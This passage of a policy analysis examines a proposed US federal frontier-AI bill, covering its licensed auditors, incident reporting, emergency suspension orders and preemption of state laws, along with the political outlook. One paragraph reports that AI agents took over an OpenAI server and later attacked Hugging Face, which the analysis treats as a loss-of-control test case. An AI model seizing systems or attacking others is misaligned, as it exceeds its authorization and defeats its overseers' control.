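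The licensed auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, have a harder job than the auditors in Illinois. An Illinois auditor reports on whether a company followed its own rules. A federal auditor would also judge whether the rules were good enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The process works like this:

1. An auditor applies for a license, showing that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.
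2. A very large developer hires the auditor and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The auditor reports to the developer and to Commerce at least every six months and recommends corrections.
4. Within 14 days the developer describes what it will do about them, and within another seven the auditor gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

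The bill does not require developers to adopt an auditor's recommendations, and its penalties for very large developers cover failures to cooperate and report, not failures to fix a problem. Commerce might try to require corrections by rule. Otherwise, a company could openly reject its auditor's advice without penalty unless the danger became imminent. The bill also shields licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. That protection would probably attract more auditors, but it removes one reason for them to be careful, so the threat of losing their license would have to keep them careful instead.

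The federal bill's rule on reporting incidents is broader than California's. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its weights. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours to report it to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI staff found that the agents had taken over one of the company's servers. If that was a loss of control, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it took the server offline.

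Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continued. A month of noncompliance could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. A federal lawsuit would pause a state lawsuit over the same violation.

The bill does not mention CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the reports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. Commerce could presumably assign CAISI's testers to the new office, but the bill provides no money for this beyond registration fees, which may pay only for the registry. The June draft was better on this point, since an office with no budget would struggle to judge whether an auditor's methods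 were sound.

### Orders, tests and licenses

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would fill the largest gap in existing federal law, the lack of any clear power to stop a dangerous release. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model, even one that a company used only internally, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk on the same scale as in the state laws.

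In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would carry the burden of proof. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

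Suppose again that a company plans to release, in seven days, a model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Under section 8 the secretary could stop the release that week. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, though it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Under Section 8, a company could not ask a judge to review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. If a court treated the provisional order as a restraint on speech, a wait of up to 45 days would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires prompt access to a judge. Congress could fix both flaws by allowing an appeal within days.

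The second flaw is that section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export control letter or an FTC lawsuit against the same release could become unenforceable if that risk was a substantial part of the reason for the action. The clause would protect companies from improvised pressure, but any such restriction would depend on one cabinet secretary's willingness to act.

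The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part and handing over whatever the department requested, which could include code and weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A model would not have to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could release one that did badly. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

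The two senators had gone further in 2023, outlining an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models. Section 8 is easier to defend in court than licensing because the government has to justify stopping a developer, whereas a license requires the developer to satisfy officials before it acts. But section 8 works only if the government learns of the danger in time, and the auditors' duty to refer imminent dangers within 72 hours would cover only the very largest companies.

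A more recent Senate proposal, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act of October 2026, relies on civil and criminal liability after an agent hacks someone.

### How far section 9(b) would limit the states

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It has four savings clauses, which protect:

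- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for businesses and people who use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers over building, testing or releasing models
- laws protecting minors from harm by AI systems
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI

H.R. 9925 sets no expiry date for section 9 or any other provision, so its ban on state rules would last until Congress repealed it. At a debate in Washington on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The three-year limit was in the June draft.

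The word "new" is a drafting mistake that invites a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, is not new and therefore survives. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the sponsors were targeting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "enforce" also suggests they meant to cover existing laws. But judges give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text, and Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

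The ban is also wider than the federal duties, because it protects every AI developer, including those that have never trained a model with 10^26 operations. If a smaller company's model helped someone attack a water system, federal law would not require the company to report it, and section 9(b) would prevent a state from requiring a report.

Timing makes this worse, because Section 9 has no delayed start and the federal duties come later. If Congress reintroduced the same text and the president signed it on March 1, 2027, state reporting rules would lapse that day. Commerce would have until August 28 to set up its own reporting system, and companies could not use it before then. Federal frameworks and yearly audits would not be due until March 2028. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to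 keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. This timing gap is the easiest of the bill's problems to fix, and there is no good argument for leaving it.

Section 9(b) leaves some important state powers in place. California's ban on the defense that an AI system acted autonomously would probably survive because it does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. On a plain reading, a state ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later removed, would also survive. The bill would thus preempt rules that a company can easily follow in several states at once but spare rules that could force it to build different models for different states. The June draft's ban on state rules for development would have better addressed rules that could require different models.

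### One state rule under a ceiling and a floor

As introduced, H.R. 9925 bars states from requiring more than federal law does in the three subjects it covers, which makes federal law a ceiling. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would replace this with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people better than the federal act would stay in force, and the act would override weaker ones. She has not released the full text.

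The July text would void, for example, a state rule requiring AI developers to tell the attorney general within 24 hours whenever one of their agents enters another organization's computers without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. The rule would meet both of the text's conditions, since it imposes an obligation on developers and falls within the listed subject of incident reporting, which includes reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". No savings clause would protect it, because it targets AI developers and has nothing to do with minors or the state's own computers.

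The state rule would remain in force under Trahan's federal floor because its deadline is shorter than the federal 72 hours and it covers break-ins that might not count as a loss of control. A company would have to file both a state and a federal report, with the state report due first.

The state could also redraft the rule to cover any business whose software enters someone else's computers without permission. That version would not single out AI developers, so it would have a good chance of surviving even under the July text.

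| State rule | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour report when an agent breaks into another organization | Void | Survives |
| California's 15-day incident report | Void, unless SB 53 is not "new" | Probably gives way to the 72-hour federal rule |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Void, unless SB 315 is not "new" | Unclear, because the federal bill also requires yearly audits |
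| Utah's proposed child protection plans for chatbots | Survive under the clause on minors | Survive |
| California's whistleblower protections | Probably survive, because section 9(b) does not mention them | Survive |

The Illinois row shows a weakness of a floor: someone has to decide what "more protective" means. A state law might have a shorter deadline but cover fewer companies. Federal health privacy rules, which let stricter state laws stand, define "more stringent" in detail and apply the test to one provision at a time. Trahan's text needs a similar definition, or companies and attorneys general will spend years arguing over what the phrase means. It should also say whether a state whose weaker rule is preempted still receives a copy of the federal report.

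### The case for a national standard

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December 1 audience that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that inconsistent rules would cost small businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in March that 50 sets of rules would stifle innovation and endanger the American lead in AI.

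CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate has little bearing on frontier safety, because a law that makes a few developers publish safety plans does not slow a dentist's adoption of billing software. Schruers's examples concern online safety instead, such as state laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed for them.

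The argument for national rules is stronger when it concerns future state laws. California, New York and Illinois copied one another, but the next state doesn't have to follow them. If five states each required their own certificate before release, everyone would have to wait for the slowest state. A national agency could also use classified evidence that no state can demand.

### The case for state freedom

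State legislators reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against the June draft, warning that industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". The signers included Fiefia, whose frontier bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it.

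Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has consistently argued that the president cannot erase state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Unions also have an interest in preserving state laws, because states regulate how employers use AI to hire and monitor workers. Both House bills would leave most of those rules in place, so the greater danger to unions is that either bill could set a precedent for broader preemption later.

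The main argument for state freedom is that states could act if federal regulation failed. An under secretary who answers to the president could write weak rules or none, and a federal ceiling would prevent states from adopting stronger ones. The argument still leaves room for federal control in some areas. Fiefia himself told the December audience that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

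### The case for a floor

A federal floor would give people in all 50 states some protection while letting state legislatures respond to incidents that federal rules missed. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections, match them in federal law, and leave any remaining contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. If the federal rule were strong enough, few states would exceed it, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want.

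Industry objects that a federal floor could leave companies with the patchwork of state rules they have now. The data breach laws suggest that a patchwork is a small problem for reports and published frameworks, but it would be a large one for rules on training or release. Congress should therefore set a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a single national rule for training and release. State reporting rules should stay in force until the federal ones begin. Neither version of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach.

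### The case for building capacity first

LawAI's idea of "radical optionality" is more about the timing of regulation than the division of power. Governments do not yet know which rules advanced AI will need, so LawAI argues that they should first build the ability to understand and respond to the technology by hiring experts, learning about incidents and having emergency powers ready. It also argues that they should avoid locking in heavy rules that may prove wrong.

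Much of the FRONTIER Act fits this approach, including its incident reports and section 8 orders. A permanent ban on state rules does not fit, because it gives up an option the country may want later. The mandatory testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits, because it would inform officials before they decided on a licensing system.

Building government capacity could become a substitute for making rules. CAISI has tested models since 2024 and still cannot delay a release. Identifying a danger helps officials only slightly if they have no power to act on it, so a statute that builds capacity should also include at least one power to compel.

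### Where the sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Industry groups expect state laws to diverge and become expensive, while their opponents point out that the three frontier laws closely resemble one another. The next few state legislative sessions will provide evidence. It is also unknown whether a federal office would have enough staff, whether licensed auditors would be independent, and whether Congress would update an obsolete statute. Congress's failure to renew the chemical plant program, which almost nobody opposed, is a reason to doubt that it would.

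Better evidence would not settle the whole debate. Some people consider a duplicate rule a smaller mistake than a missing one, while others fear that caution will deprive the country of cures, jobs and its lead over China. People also disagree about who should decide. Supporters of a national standard consider California's influence over Texans undemocratic, while state legislators find it no more democratic for a closely divided Congress to cancel laws that their own voters wanted.

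Both camps are influenced by how much they trust the officials in power. A Democrat who wants strong federal regulation may hesitate to give Trump's commerce secretary sole authority over AI, and a Republican who usually defends the states may not want California to govern it. A statute will outlast both administrations, so a good test for any proposal is whether its supporters would still want it if the other party ran the Commerce Department.

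### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and they will need Trump to sign the bill. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republicans in the House. A floor offers Trump much less than the single standard he has demanded, so he has little reason to sign one unless the industry asks him to.

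LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends at the start of January. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan may advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build better ones.

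Democratic leaders have not decided who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members also plans to write AI bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

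State legislatures may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's Republican-controlled legislature in 2027.
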